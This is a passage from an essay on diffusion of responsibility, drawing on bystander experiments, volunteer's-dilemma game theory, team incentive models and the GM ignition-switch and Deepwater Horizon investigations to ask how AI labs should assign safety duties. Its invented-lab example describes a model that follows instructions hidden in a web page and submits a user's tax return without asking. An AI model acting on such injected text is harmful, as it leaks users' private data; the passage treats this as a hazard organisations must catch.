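Many more experiments followed the one in 1968, and *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous, and in certain dangerous emergencies the presence of others did not reduce helping. Fischer and colleagues favoured the explanation that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, so they become more alarmed and are more likely to help.

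An earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer shows how much less likely people can be to help when someone else is present. According to The Psychologist, participants witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants went to help if they were alone, but only 6 percent did if someone was sitting with them. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

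Sharing the duty did serious harm when the danger looked minor and hardly any when it was obvious. In the first case, two people each help with probability 0.06, so by the formula for groups the woman has about a 12 percent chance of getting help, far below her chance with one person alone. In the second, each helps with probability 0.40, so her chance is 64 percent, well above the 44 percent with one person.

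Real public conflicts fit the second pattern. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious assaults. In 91 percent of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by 1.1. At that rate, ten more people would raise an 80 percent chance of help to about 91 percent.

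The footage undermines the idea that a crowd usually stands by while a victim suffers. It doesn't disprove the bystander effect, and Philpot and colleagues did not claim that it does. They had no lone bystanders for comparison, so each person in a crowd may still have been less willing to act than they would have been alone. They also counted a calming gesture as an intervention, and most of the conflicts took place around bars and shops in city centres.

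Two recent studies used written scenarios and found small effects. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, about 1,550 people in Spain read about an assault with either one witness or several. Those who read about several witnesses rated the bystander as slightly less responsible (5.14 instead of 5.45), but were about as willing to call the police or help the victim. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* found that people were less likely to call the police or help the victim when there were other bystanders, but their other responses did not change. Since the students in 1968 did not notice that the presence of others had affected them, people's stated intentions are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect.

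Many early signs of trouble in an AI model don't look dangerous. An engineer can easily think of a harmless explanation for three failures in two hundred runs. Fischer's findings suggest that a shared duty is least reliable for hazards like these, and that a company could reduce the problem without changing who is responsible, by making it clearer to everyone how serious a result is.

### Problems that everybody at work knows about

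In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) studied whether employees tell their managers about problems. They found that when several people know about a problem, each becomes less willing to raise it. A problem can therefore be widely known among the staff without anyone telling the manager.

The researchers ran three studies, summarised by Maryland Smith Research (2019), the research site of the University of Maryland's business school. One surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company. Because a survey like this can show only a correlation, the researchers added two experiments. In one, 163 undergraduates worked in a small hierarchy in a laboratory, where they could speak up to a superior. In the other, 440 working adults in the United States read a scenario and responded to it.

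Fear of punishment, or a belief that speaking up is pointless, could also explain why employees stay silent. In all three studies, the result held after the researchers allowed for how safe people felt and whether they expected to make a difference. Protecting employees at AI companies from retaliation may therefore not be enough to make them talk. Even engineers with nothing to fear might keep quiet about a flaw that everyone on their floor had been discussing for weeks.

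The effect was stronger when an employee's colleagues got on well with their managers. Good relations make it easier for everyone to talk to managers, so each person has more reason to think that somebody else has already mentioned the problem. A friendly company whose leaders are always available could be especially prone to this.

As with the seizure experiment, though, the finding concerns each employee's willingness to speak, and a manager needs to hear about a problem only once. If ten people know about it and each is half as willing to raise it as someone who alone knew would be, the manager may well be more likely to hear about it with the ten. The danger is greater when they all stay quiet for the same reason, and they could easily all believe that the boss must already know.

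Economists have studied a more costly kind of speaking up. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019), one player proposed how to divide a pot of money, and the others could reject the offer. Some of these others, the insiders, knew the size of the pot, while the outsiders did not. If the pot was small, a fair offer could look stingy to the outsiders, so an insider who revealed the pot's size might save the deal and her own share. If the pot was large, an insider had nothing to gain by revealing its size and could only have done so for the outsiders' sake.

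Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016), in *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, an earlier version of the same work, reported that insiders who stood to gain did not leave it to others to speak up, even though they could have earned more by letting someone else do it. When the motive was purely altruistic, the presence of other insiders made people much less likely to speak up.

An engineer who reports a hazard before a launch is usually in the altruistic position, because the report would protect strangers while a delay would hurt her and her colleagues. Grimm and colleagues concluded that whistleblowing policies should ensure that insiders see a benefit to their own group. At a lab, this could mean treating a flaw that a team catches as a success for that team, instead of as the reason it missed its date. Results from a game played for small sums can't show how people behave when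 their careers are at stake, but they suggest that the amount of diffusion depends on who gains from speaking up.

### From strangers to colleagues

Most bystander experiments used strangers who met once, but engineers know each other, so the bystander effect should be weaker among them. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the bystanders were not strangers. *The Responsive Bystander* (Levine and Crowther, 2008) reports that, in a scenario of street violence, a larger group discouraged people from intervening when the others were strangers but encouraged them when the others were friends.

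These results are hard to reconcile with the silence that Hussain and colleagues found among co-workers. Familiarity may help because friends back each other up. Backup makes confronting a violent man safer, but it matters less when someone is deciding whether to send a message, since a second message adds little once the first has arrived. On this explanation, familiarity would help more when an engineer has to oppose a launch in front of her superiors than when she only has to report a bug.

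Colleagues also differ from the students in the 1968 experiment because they meet again. The students had six minutes to act, whereas an engineer who says nothing on Monday can check whether anyone else has spoken up and raise the problem on Thursday. But delay can also discourage her from speaking, because a flaw that has been on a list for three months without any objection begins to look like one that somebody has judged acceptable. And if she raises a false alarm, she has to keep working with the people whose launch she held up, while a stranger could walk away from the embarrassment.

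The experiments also involved quick, simple acts. The students only had to walk down a corridor and tell someone, and Darley and Latané pointed out that anyone can do this, whatever their training. That is close to noticing and reporting a hazard, but much less like spending a week retraining a model, where people may weigh the effort and leave the work to others, as in a volunteer's dilemma.

The most useful difference between a company and a street fight is that a company can assign tasks in advance. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which Meta tested what happens when a company does this. Before a change to Meta's software goes live, at least one other engineer has to review and accept it. Engineers often ask a whole team to review their change instead of a particular person, and the researchers suspected that each team member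 was waiting for the others.

Meta ran a randomised trial covering 12,500 code authors in the spring of 2023. When an author had asked only a team to review a change, the system chose one of the three people it ranked most suitable and assigned that person by name. Changes then spent 11.6 percent less time in review. The researchers found no sign that reviewers were rushing, and Meta adopted the system for every change that had only a team assigned.

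This is unusually direct evidence, because it comes from working engineers at a company that builds AI models and concerns checking, one of the five duties. The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more mistakes. It also can't show whether team members had been making less effort or, like the three baseball players, were unsure whose turn it was, because naming a reviewer would fix either problem.

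An improvement of 11.6 percent also means that the teams had already been doing the reviews without a named person, only more slowly. A major reason was Meta's rule that a change could not go live until someone accepted it, which gave the change's author a strong reason to chase reviewers. Nothing comparable holds up a launch whose date is already set.

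## When waiting for another team is the rational choice

Waiting may also serve a team better than acting, so it can leave safety work to others even if it hasn't misread their calm and feels no less responsible. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which this happens and links it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had found.

### The arithmetic of waiting

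At the invented company, any of the four teams could fix the flaw that makes the model obey hidden instructions. Suppose the fix takes a week, and that without it the launch will go wrong and every team will spend five weeks on emergency repairs. A team would make the fix if no other team were going to, since one week of work would save it five, but it would do nothing if it knew another team was already making the fix. The best choice therefore depends on what the other teams do, unlike in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does.

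Let *b* be the benefit to each team if anyone acts, *c* what a team loses by acting, *n* the number of teams and *q* the chance that any one team waits. A team that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A team that waits gets *b* unless all the other teams wait too, which happens with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹).

If acting paid better, every team would act, and then each would wish it had waited. If waiting paid better, nobody would act, and each would wish it had. If all the teams behave alike, they can settle only where the two choices pay the same:

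*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The chance that all *n* teams stay idle is *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). In the example *c*/*b* is 0.2, with these results:

| Teams | Chance that a given team stays idle | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
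| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 58% | 12% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

The last column never goes above 20 percent, however many teams there are. From any one team's point of view, the chance that all the others stay idle is *c*/*b*, because at any higher risk the team would make the fix itself. The launch goes wrong only if that team stays idle too, so the chance of a bad launch can't exceed *c*/*b*.

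The time the fix takes therefore matters more than the number of teams. If it took four weeks instead of one, the fix would still be worth making, but all four teams would leave it undone 74 percent of the time.

Waiting also wastes effort when more than one team ends up making the same fix. Each team gains *b* − *c*, or four weeks, on average. It would gain the same by making every fix itself, so it gets no benefit from the other three teams. The four teams together gain 16 weeks, but they would gain 19 if one team made the fix and the others relied on it. They lose the other three weeks partly to launches that nobody fixed and partly to duplicate fixes.

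### What changes when one team has the job

Suppose the chief executive announces that the tools team will make the fix. The tools team now knows that nobody else will, which puts it in the first row of the table. It acts because one week is less than five. The other teams know this and get on with their own work. Nobody gains by departing from the plan, so the chief executive doesn't need a bonus or a threat to enforce it.

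The teams could reach the same result by talking, which the basic game rules out. An engineer who writes "we'll take this one" in the chat channel has named an owner without the chief executive's help. A general duty could work well in a company where people reliably do that. It also helps if one team can act with much less effort than the rest, because everyone can then guess who should do it. The product team would be in that position if it could turn off browsing in five minutes. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* supports the idea that differences between members make a group more likely to act.

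Naming an owner is enough only if the work is worth the effort for that owner. If the leak would mostly hurt customers and take up only half a week of the tools team's time, the team would not spend a week fixing it even if no other team could.

In an experiment by Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017, *Let Me, or Let George?*), all but one member of a group received $10, and any of them could give up a small sum so that the remaining member would get most of that amount too. When only one person could help, about a fifth refused to give up $1 and about two-fifths refused to give up $4. A company that names an owner for demanding work may still have to give the owner a reason to do it.

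### Whether larger groups fail more often

The model predicts that as a group gets larger, each member will act less often and the group as a whole will fail more often. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the first prediction but typically do not find the second effect.

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of two to 12 people playing for money. In larger groups, each person volunteered less often, but it was also rarer for nobody to volunteer. An online book chapter, *Application*, re-analysed the data, in which volunteering cost a quarter of what each player stood to gain from it. The volunteer rates below come from the chapter's fitted model, and the last two columns follow from the formula for groups.

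| Players | Volunteer rate, theory | Volunteer rate, fitted to the data | No volunteer, theory | No volunteer, from the fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

In large groups, people volunteered more often than the theory predicts. The difference is only a few percentage points per person, but a group of 12 has 12 chances to benefit from it. Goeree and colleagues explained most of the difference by assuming that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. One person who volunteers "by mistake" is enough to help everyone, and a large group is more likely to include such a person.

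Some people also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues gave each potential helper 30 seconds to volunteer. Between 15 and 36 percent chose to volunteer at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether the researchers would announce the helper's name. That choice makes sense only for someone who would rather pay than let another person pay. Even at 15 percent, a group of four has about a 48 percent chance of including at least one such person, a group of ten has an 80 percent chance, and a group of thirty is almost certain to include one.

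Small groups often failed to produce a volunteer in the largest of these laboratory experiments. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play a game once, in groups of three, 15, 39 or about a hundred. Everyone in a group got 10 euros if anyone volunteered. Of the groups of three, 67 percent had a volunteer when volunteering cost 5 euros, but only 41 percent did when it cost 8 euros. All 16 of the larger groups had at least one volunteer, whatever the cost. The larger groups also wasted a lot of money. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid 5 euros each when one volunteer would have been enough.

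The results for groups of three are more worrying for the invented company, which has hundreds of engineers but only four teams. The company resembles the large groups if any engineer can make a fix on her own initiative. But if she needs her manager's permission to spend a week on it, only the four managers are deciding, and each would have to give up a lot of engineering time.

People may also wait too long. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 percent of groups succeeded, but roughly two-thirds of those found one only in the final moments. A team that waits until the day before a launch may not have time for a fix that takes a week. Larger groups may help here too. In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, Campos-Mercade found that individuals in larger groups helped later,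 but the person in need got help sooner because only the first helper's timing matters.

Among these experiments, the one most like ordinary work found no effect of group size. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate forum comments for hate speech. After a first batch, each worker could volunteer to rate 30 more comments. If anyone on the team did, every member got a €0.90 bonus. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had three, 30 or 300 members.

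The workers knew they could let someone else do it. About 93 percent remembered the size of their team, and people were more willing to continue when their bonus depended on them alone. Those who expected a colleague to volunteer were more likely to volunteer too, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that the workers did not want to seem selfish. When the researchers told another set of workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the pay, larger teams did make people less willing to volunteer.

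Safety work at a lab has an obvious purpose, so many engineers may do it without calculating whether a colleague will. But rating 30 comments is a small job, and none of these workers had a manager who wanted them to do other work that week.

This evidence better supports the model's prediction that people hold back when acting is hard. A company can respond by making safety fixes easier as well as by naming who makes them.

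### When every team has to contribute

One volunteer can fix one flaw, but some safety work needs effort from everybody, such as when each team has to test its own part of the model. Bergstrom and colleagues thought that keen volunteers could overcome the temptation to leave things to others unless a task needed many people to take part. A company might try to motivate everyone by paying all four teams equal shares of a bonus pool that grows with the safety of the finished model. The trouble takes two lines to show:

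An hour of testing costs a team $100 and adds $200 to the pool. The team receives a quarter of that, or $50, so it skips the testing.

The economist Bengt Holmstrom analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, restates it as the problem of how to pay team members who can observe only the team's total output, not one another's effort. If the company always pays out the whole pool, no way of dividing it works. A team puts in the right number of hours only if it receives the full $200 that its last hour adds. To give all four teams that incentive, the company would have to pay out $800 for every extra $200.

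Holmstrom's remedy was to let the company keep the money when the result is poor. Suppose it pays each team $200 if the four teams together do four hours of testing, and pays nobody anything if they do less. A team that skips its hour now saves $100 and loses $200. But Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, pointed out that this does not generally work if the members dislike risk. He showed that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is bad, can succeed in more cases than any other contract that pays out the whole pool, though a lab seems very unlikely to adopt one.

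Group rewards are harder still to apply to safety work, because even the team's total output is hard to see. A serious failure may happen years after the work, or may never happen even if nobody did the work.

Better information about who did what is a gentler remedy. *How to share it out* (2017) found that even an unreliable ranking of members' efforts can solve the problem, and many companies already collect such rankings. Ranking members makes them compete, but Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, an earlier version of his paper, describes competition as valuable only for the information it reveals. For a lab, this suggests recording which team ran which tests instead of relying on a company-wide safety bonus. Giving each team its own part of the testing would make that record much easier to keep.

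### Dividing a week between shipping and safety tests

The discussion so far has assumed that each team does only safety work. Engineers also have features to ship, and managers can count features more easily than accidents that didn't happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that combine tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are hard to measure. Their first example is teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores and may respond by neglecting to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

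Suppose an engineer likes her work enough to put in 40 hours a week on a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Her manager asks for 30 hours on features and 10 on safety tests, and she agrees. The manager can see the features but can't tell a careful test from a careless one. He then adds a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of features. Moving an hour from tests to features now earns her $20 and takes no extra work, so she moves all 10. She may also work a little longer, but only on features.

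If the product is worthless without any testing, the company would have done better to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this for a job in which the unmeasured work is essential and draws on the same supply of effort as the measured work. Their result holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

Most cases are less extreme, and the general version shows what decides them. If the company can measure shipping accurately, the best reward for an hour of it is

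value of an hour of shipping − *k* × value of an hour of tests,

where *k* is the number of test hours that the engineer drops for each extra hour of shipping. Say an hour of shipping is worth $100 to the company and an hour of tests $150. If *k* is 1, the formula gives minus $50, so the company should not reward shipping at all. If *k* is one half, the best reward is $25. If the tasks don't compete, it is the full $100. When the measure of shipping is noisy and the engineer dislikes risk, the company should pay less than these amounts.

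A lab that pays people for shipping, as evidence from product managers suggests some companies do, can't expect much from also telling them that safety is their job. To get more testing without moving the work elsewhere, it can either make shipping less rewarding or restrict it directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as substitutes for rewards and expect employers to use them most when good work is hard to measure. Meta, for example, requires another engineer to accept each change before it goes live. A lab could similarly reserve every Friday for tests.

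### The case for separate staff

Holmstrom and Milgrom then considered how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They found, first, that no task should affect both workers' pay. Paying a worker by results exposes her to luck in how the employer measures them, and the employer has to compensate her for that risk. If both workers' pay depends on the same task, the employer has to compensate both. The employer could instead rearrange the same hours so that each task belongs to one worker, and pay for the risk only once.

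They called this the first formal derivation in incentive research of "the principle of unity of responsibility". It supports the critics' view of who should do the safety work and answer for it. It doesn't count against a general duty to notice hazards, because sharing responsibility is costly only when pay depends on the result.

Their other finding, which bears more directly on safety departments, is that the employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the hardest to the other. Suppose two engineers each spend half the week on features and half on tests. The company has to keep the bonus for features low, or both will neglect the tests. If one engineer only builds features and the other only tests, the company can pay the first a large bonus, since she has no tests to neglect. The second earns a salary and has no better-paid task to tempt her away from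 testing.

This argument supports having dedicated safety staff but doesn't establish whom they should report to. Both workers in the model have the same employer, who wants features and tests in the right proportion. A real research leader who also runs safety may not want that balance. If the board judges her by release dates, she is in the same position as the engineer with the bonus, which is a reason to give safety staff a separate reporting line as well.

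Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that fits their account of pay. American electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Neither comparison tests their advice on dividing jobs, because neither shows what happens when a company takes a hard-to-measure task away from the people doing the rest of the work.

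### Assumptions that a defender can reject

A defender of embedded safety work can deny that shipping and testing compete for time. An engineer who has just built the browsing tool knows how it might fail, and could write a good test in an hour that would take an outsider a day. Because building the tool has made testing easier for her, *k* may be negative, and rewarding shipping would also encourage testing. In the model, this result depends only on how one task changes the effort she needs for the other. Her finding the tests easier to write is therefore a reason to leave them with her, even if they add nothing to the product's value for customers, and that value alone would not be a reason.

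Some safety work also can't be moved to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that employers cannot always separate maintaining quality from producing output, and that their model exaggerates how freely employers can group tasks. When the data team decides which web pages the model will learn from, it is deciding about both safety and performance. A safety department could review that choice afterwards but could not make the safety decision separately.

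The lab could instead make safety easier to measure. It could count how many times in a thousand the model obeys an instruction hidden in a test page, and reward the training team for lowering the number. That would remove much of the reason for separate staff, but it would also give the team a reason to train the model on those pages. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who improved her rating by giving her pupils the answers to a statewide exam. So someone outside the team would have to choose the test pages and keep them secret.

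Unlike the engineer in the example, many real engineers care whether they ship or test, and some joined a lab because of its work on safety. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) models companies that narrow people's jobs to stop them from putting their effort wherever the reward turns out to be highest. Companies have less reason to do this when workers have moral standards of their own. Contrary to Holmstrom and Milgrom, Balmaceda also found that the case for narrow jobs weakens when tasks are easier to substitute for each other. So even if every hour of testing is an hour lost to shipping, the tests don't necessarily belong in a separate department.

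## What accident investigations found when safety duties were spread out

Economists can work out how to divide tasks by assuming that the employer knows every task. In a real company, a danger may fall between two tasks, so that nobody is assigned to deal with it. Accident investigators are well placed to find such gaps because they can read years of emails and minutes and question the people who wrote them. They have found plenty of confusion over duties, but some of the accidents they investigated happened at organisations that had safety staff, review committees and a named person in charge of the faulty part.

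### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) first analysed the problem of many hands under that name, writing about government officials. He thought the two usual responses to it, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort what responsibility means.

Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" seldom suffers much for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else who contributed. If only the organisation is to blame, all its members are equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

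He preferred to ask whether something a person did or failed to do helped cause the harm, and whether that person acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Precise questions make this easier. Investigators may well be able to name the people who skipped a usual precaution while drilling an oil well, even if nobody can name the one person who ruined the coastline. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, because some mistakes are so common in organisations that a competent manager should guard against them without knowing which subordinate will make them.

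Even so, the blame that individuals deserve may not account for all of the harm. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of Thompson's problem. In a "responsibility void", no one is responsible for the outcome that people's combined actions produce. When responsibility is fragmented, some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome.

Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) extended the problem of many hands to software, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists the four as many hands, developers who treat bugs as unavoidable, people who blame the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies all four to a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. A frontier lab could face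 several of these barriers at once, since hundreds of people shape a model and the model itself is easy to blame.

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes how responsibility might become diffuse in companies that build AI. Engineers may think their duty ends with the quality of their own product, and expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to consider wider harms. Ethicists the company consults may be outside advisers with no real say in decisions. The paper offers an explanation and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the explanation fits the labs whose safety staff can advise on a launch and can't delay it.

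### Four harmless changes

The company with four teams in the earlier example once had a model that could only read web pages and answer questions. Each team then made one change. The data team added thousands of software manuals, so the model got better at following written steps. The training team taught it to finish long tasks without stopping to ask permission. The tools team let it fill in and submit forms on web pages, and the product team gave it access to the user's stored documents.

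Each team tests its own change on the existing model and finds nothing wrong. A model that can submit forms but asks first is fairly safe, and so is one that never asks but has nothing private to send. A model with all four changes, however, can open a page, follow instructions hidden in the text, copy a user's tax return into a form and submit it without asking.

Four changes can combine in 11 ways: six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together. The teams tested none of these. Ten changes would combine in 1,013 ways, which is too many to test thoroughly, so someone has to judge which combinations look dangerous, and the company has not given anyone that job.

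A company can miss the whole hazard without losing the ability to hold people to account afterwards, and the reverse can also happen. An engineer might see the danger and report it in writing, yet the company might be unable to say later who chose to go ahead. Or the chief executive might promise to resign if the launch goes wrong, which settles who will answer for it but doesn't help anyone see the hazard. The company needs someone to examine the combined product so that hazards aren't missed, and a record of who decided and what they knew so that it can hold people to account.

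### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) had both problems for about a decade. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, a knock from a knee or the weight of a key ring could move the key out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, says the defect allegedly caused at least 13 deaths.

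GM began recalling the cars only in 2014. Its board then hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. Most of the dates below come from *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), which he gave to a Senate subcommittee. The 2009 entry comes from a House hearing.

| Year | What people knew | What GM did |
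|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Engineers knew that the key could slip and stall the car | Committees debated whether fixes were worth the cost |
| 2006 | One engineer knew that new cars would get a stronger switch | He approved it under the old part number |
| 2007 | GM staff saw that airbags were failing in Cobalts, and outsiders linked this to the switch | GM did not make the link |
| 2009 | GM worked out that the airbags depended on the car's power setting | It took four more years to trace the fault to the switch |
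| 2011 | GM staff suspected the switch, and outside lawyers warned of punitive damages | The investigation languished |
| 2013 | An expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and found that they differed | GM took another ten months to begin the recall |

In the early part of this case, naming an owner was not enough. One engineer was in charge of the Cobalt's ignition switch and had the authority to approve it, but GM also needed somebody to check his work. He approved a switch that fell far below GM's own specification, and the colleagues who investigated the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013. When he changed the switch in 2006, he kept the old part number, so they also spent years trying to work out why newer cars with apparently the same switch had such different accident figures. He told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed it.

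GM had a committee that should have noticed the connection between the ignition switch and the airbags. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), GM had chosen its members from different vehicle systems so that they could recognise when a problem in one affected another. In March 2005, engineers showed the committee two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. By then, GM had sent dealers, but not drivers, a notice about the stalling that advised customers to take unneeded items off their key chains.

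The engineers working on the problem did not know that the airbags would fail when the key moved, so they treated stalling as an inconvenience and thought it reasonable to ask whether each fix was worth the money. A committee with an expert from every area can make the same mistake if each expert waits for questions about her own system. Somebody has to ask the airbag engineer what happens when the key moves. Similarly, if OpenAI has split its Preparedness team by subject, somebody there would have to ask about combined risks.

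Ignorance explains less of the delay after 2011, when GM staff suspected the switch and lawyers had warned them about it. NAFUSA quotes Valukas as writing that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not determine who had actually decided anything. Employees described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan, left the room and did nothing, and a "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others to mean the problem was someone else's. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes his view that "a proliferation of committees" had made this possible.

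GM had made safety everyone's job. In a training presentation in May 2004, the vice president of quality for North America told employees to become "gatekeepers of quality" and to pass any problem they couldn't stop up to someone who could. But engineers who wanted a change that affected other models also became responsible for its cost in those models. In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, this gave them another reason not to volunteer. Staff told the investigators that they had heard both "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything".

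At a hearing reproduced in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Michael Burgess said that everyone at GM had responsibility to fix the problem and no one took it. Critics of a general safety duty make almost the same argument. But GM also had people whose main job was vehicle safety, and Valukas found that they did not understand how GM's own cars worked. GM's legal department had separate groups of lawyers for safety and product liability, according to ACC Docket.

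These safety staff were not fully separate from product development. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, pointed out that from 2011 they had reported, directly or through others, to Mary Barra, then head of product development. OpenAI's safety staff similarly report to an executive who also runs research. The GM case is therefore evidence against a general safety duty with no decision-maker, but also against a safety team that neither knows the product nor is independent of the people developing it.

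### Who answered for it

GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior lawyer. Representative Jan Schakowsky doubted that any senior manager had been held accountable for the culture in which the defect persisted. The company also paid $35 million, the maximum penalty for failing to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Schakowsky put GM's annual revenue at over $150 billion, so the penalty equaled about two hours of revenue.

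Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, said she had not known about the switch until around that time. Valukas did not find that she or the board had known earlier. DeGette replied that their ignorance was alarming and did not excuse the executives. Thompson's treatment of ignorance supports DeGette. A head of product development can foresee that people several levels below her may not pass bad news up, and can arrange another way for it to reach her, even though she can't be expected to foresee one bad switch among thousands of parts.

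Some critics thought Valukas had too readily believed that GM's staff were confused. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported for the recalled cars. The group added that stalling had led to over 300 safety recalls, and that GM had once lost a court case about whether loss of power on the road was a safety defect.

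The right remedy depends on what people at GM knew. If the engineers did not see the hazard, a better-informed reviewer might have saved lives as early as 2005. But if people at GM knew that stalling was dangerous and preferred to call it an inconvenience, a reviewer with no power over them would have changed little. Valukas had much more access to GM's documents than the Center did, but the company's board was paying him while lawsuits were pending, and he left questions of civil and criminal guilt to others. The court case does not show what a particular engineer knew in 2005, but it makes the company's failure to tell him harder to excuse.

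### What GM changed

Barra created the post of vice president of global vehicle safety, appointed Jeff Boyer to it, and promised him whatever resources he needed. GM added 35 safety investigators and appointed a senior lawyer to help information move between departments. It also started a programme, Speak Up For Safety, to encourage employees to report hazards and recognise those who did. DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* (2019) also mentions a new board risk committee.

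This comes close to Feigenbaum's remedy for quality problems. Everyone at GM kept the duty to notice hazards, specialists investigated them, and decisions moved up to named senior people. But Boyer, whom GM had put in charge of safety, still worked under the executive responsible for getting new cars out. In her speech to staff, which appears in Pro Rhetoric's *A Fundamental Failure*, Barra said Boyer would report to Mark Reuss, who had succeeded her as head of product development.

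By mid-June 2014, GM had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles. One recall covered over three million cars with ignition problems much like the Cobalt's, including a model GM was still building. The old arrangements had clearly missed more than one hazard. But the new investigators may have been finding old faults, or GM may have been recalling anything doubtful while Congress was watching, so the number of recalls does not show how well the new arrangements work.

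DeGette said it was not yet clear whether GM could change its culture. The time from the first report of a fault to a recall would be a better test of this than the number of recalls, if measured only for faults that first appeared after the reforms. If that time fell, it would suggest that reports were reaching someone who could act on them.

Like GM, the federal regulator, NHTSA, missed the ignition switch defect. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), the committee's majority staff described key failures and missed opportunities in the agency's analysis of the information it had. An independent agency with legal powers can therefore overlook a hazard even when its purpose is to find such hazards.

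### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil eventually escaped. A national commission traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean.

Diffusion of responsibility explains only part of this accident. Supervisors had ignored early warnings that important equipment, such as the blowout preventer, might fail. In Thompson's reading of the commission's findings, many people had the knowledge and authority to change the practices behind the mistakes, but pressure to save time and money apparently influenced their decisions more than concern for safety did. Those people were in nearly the same position as a named owner. Giving a duty to one person does not help much if that person faces the same pressure as everyone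 else.

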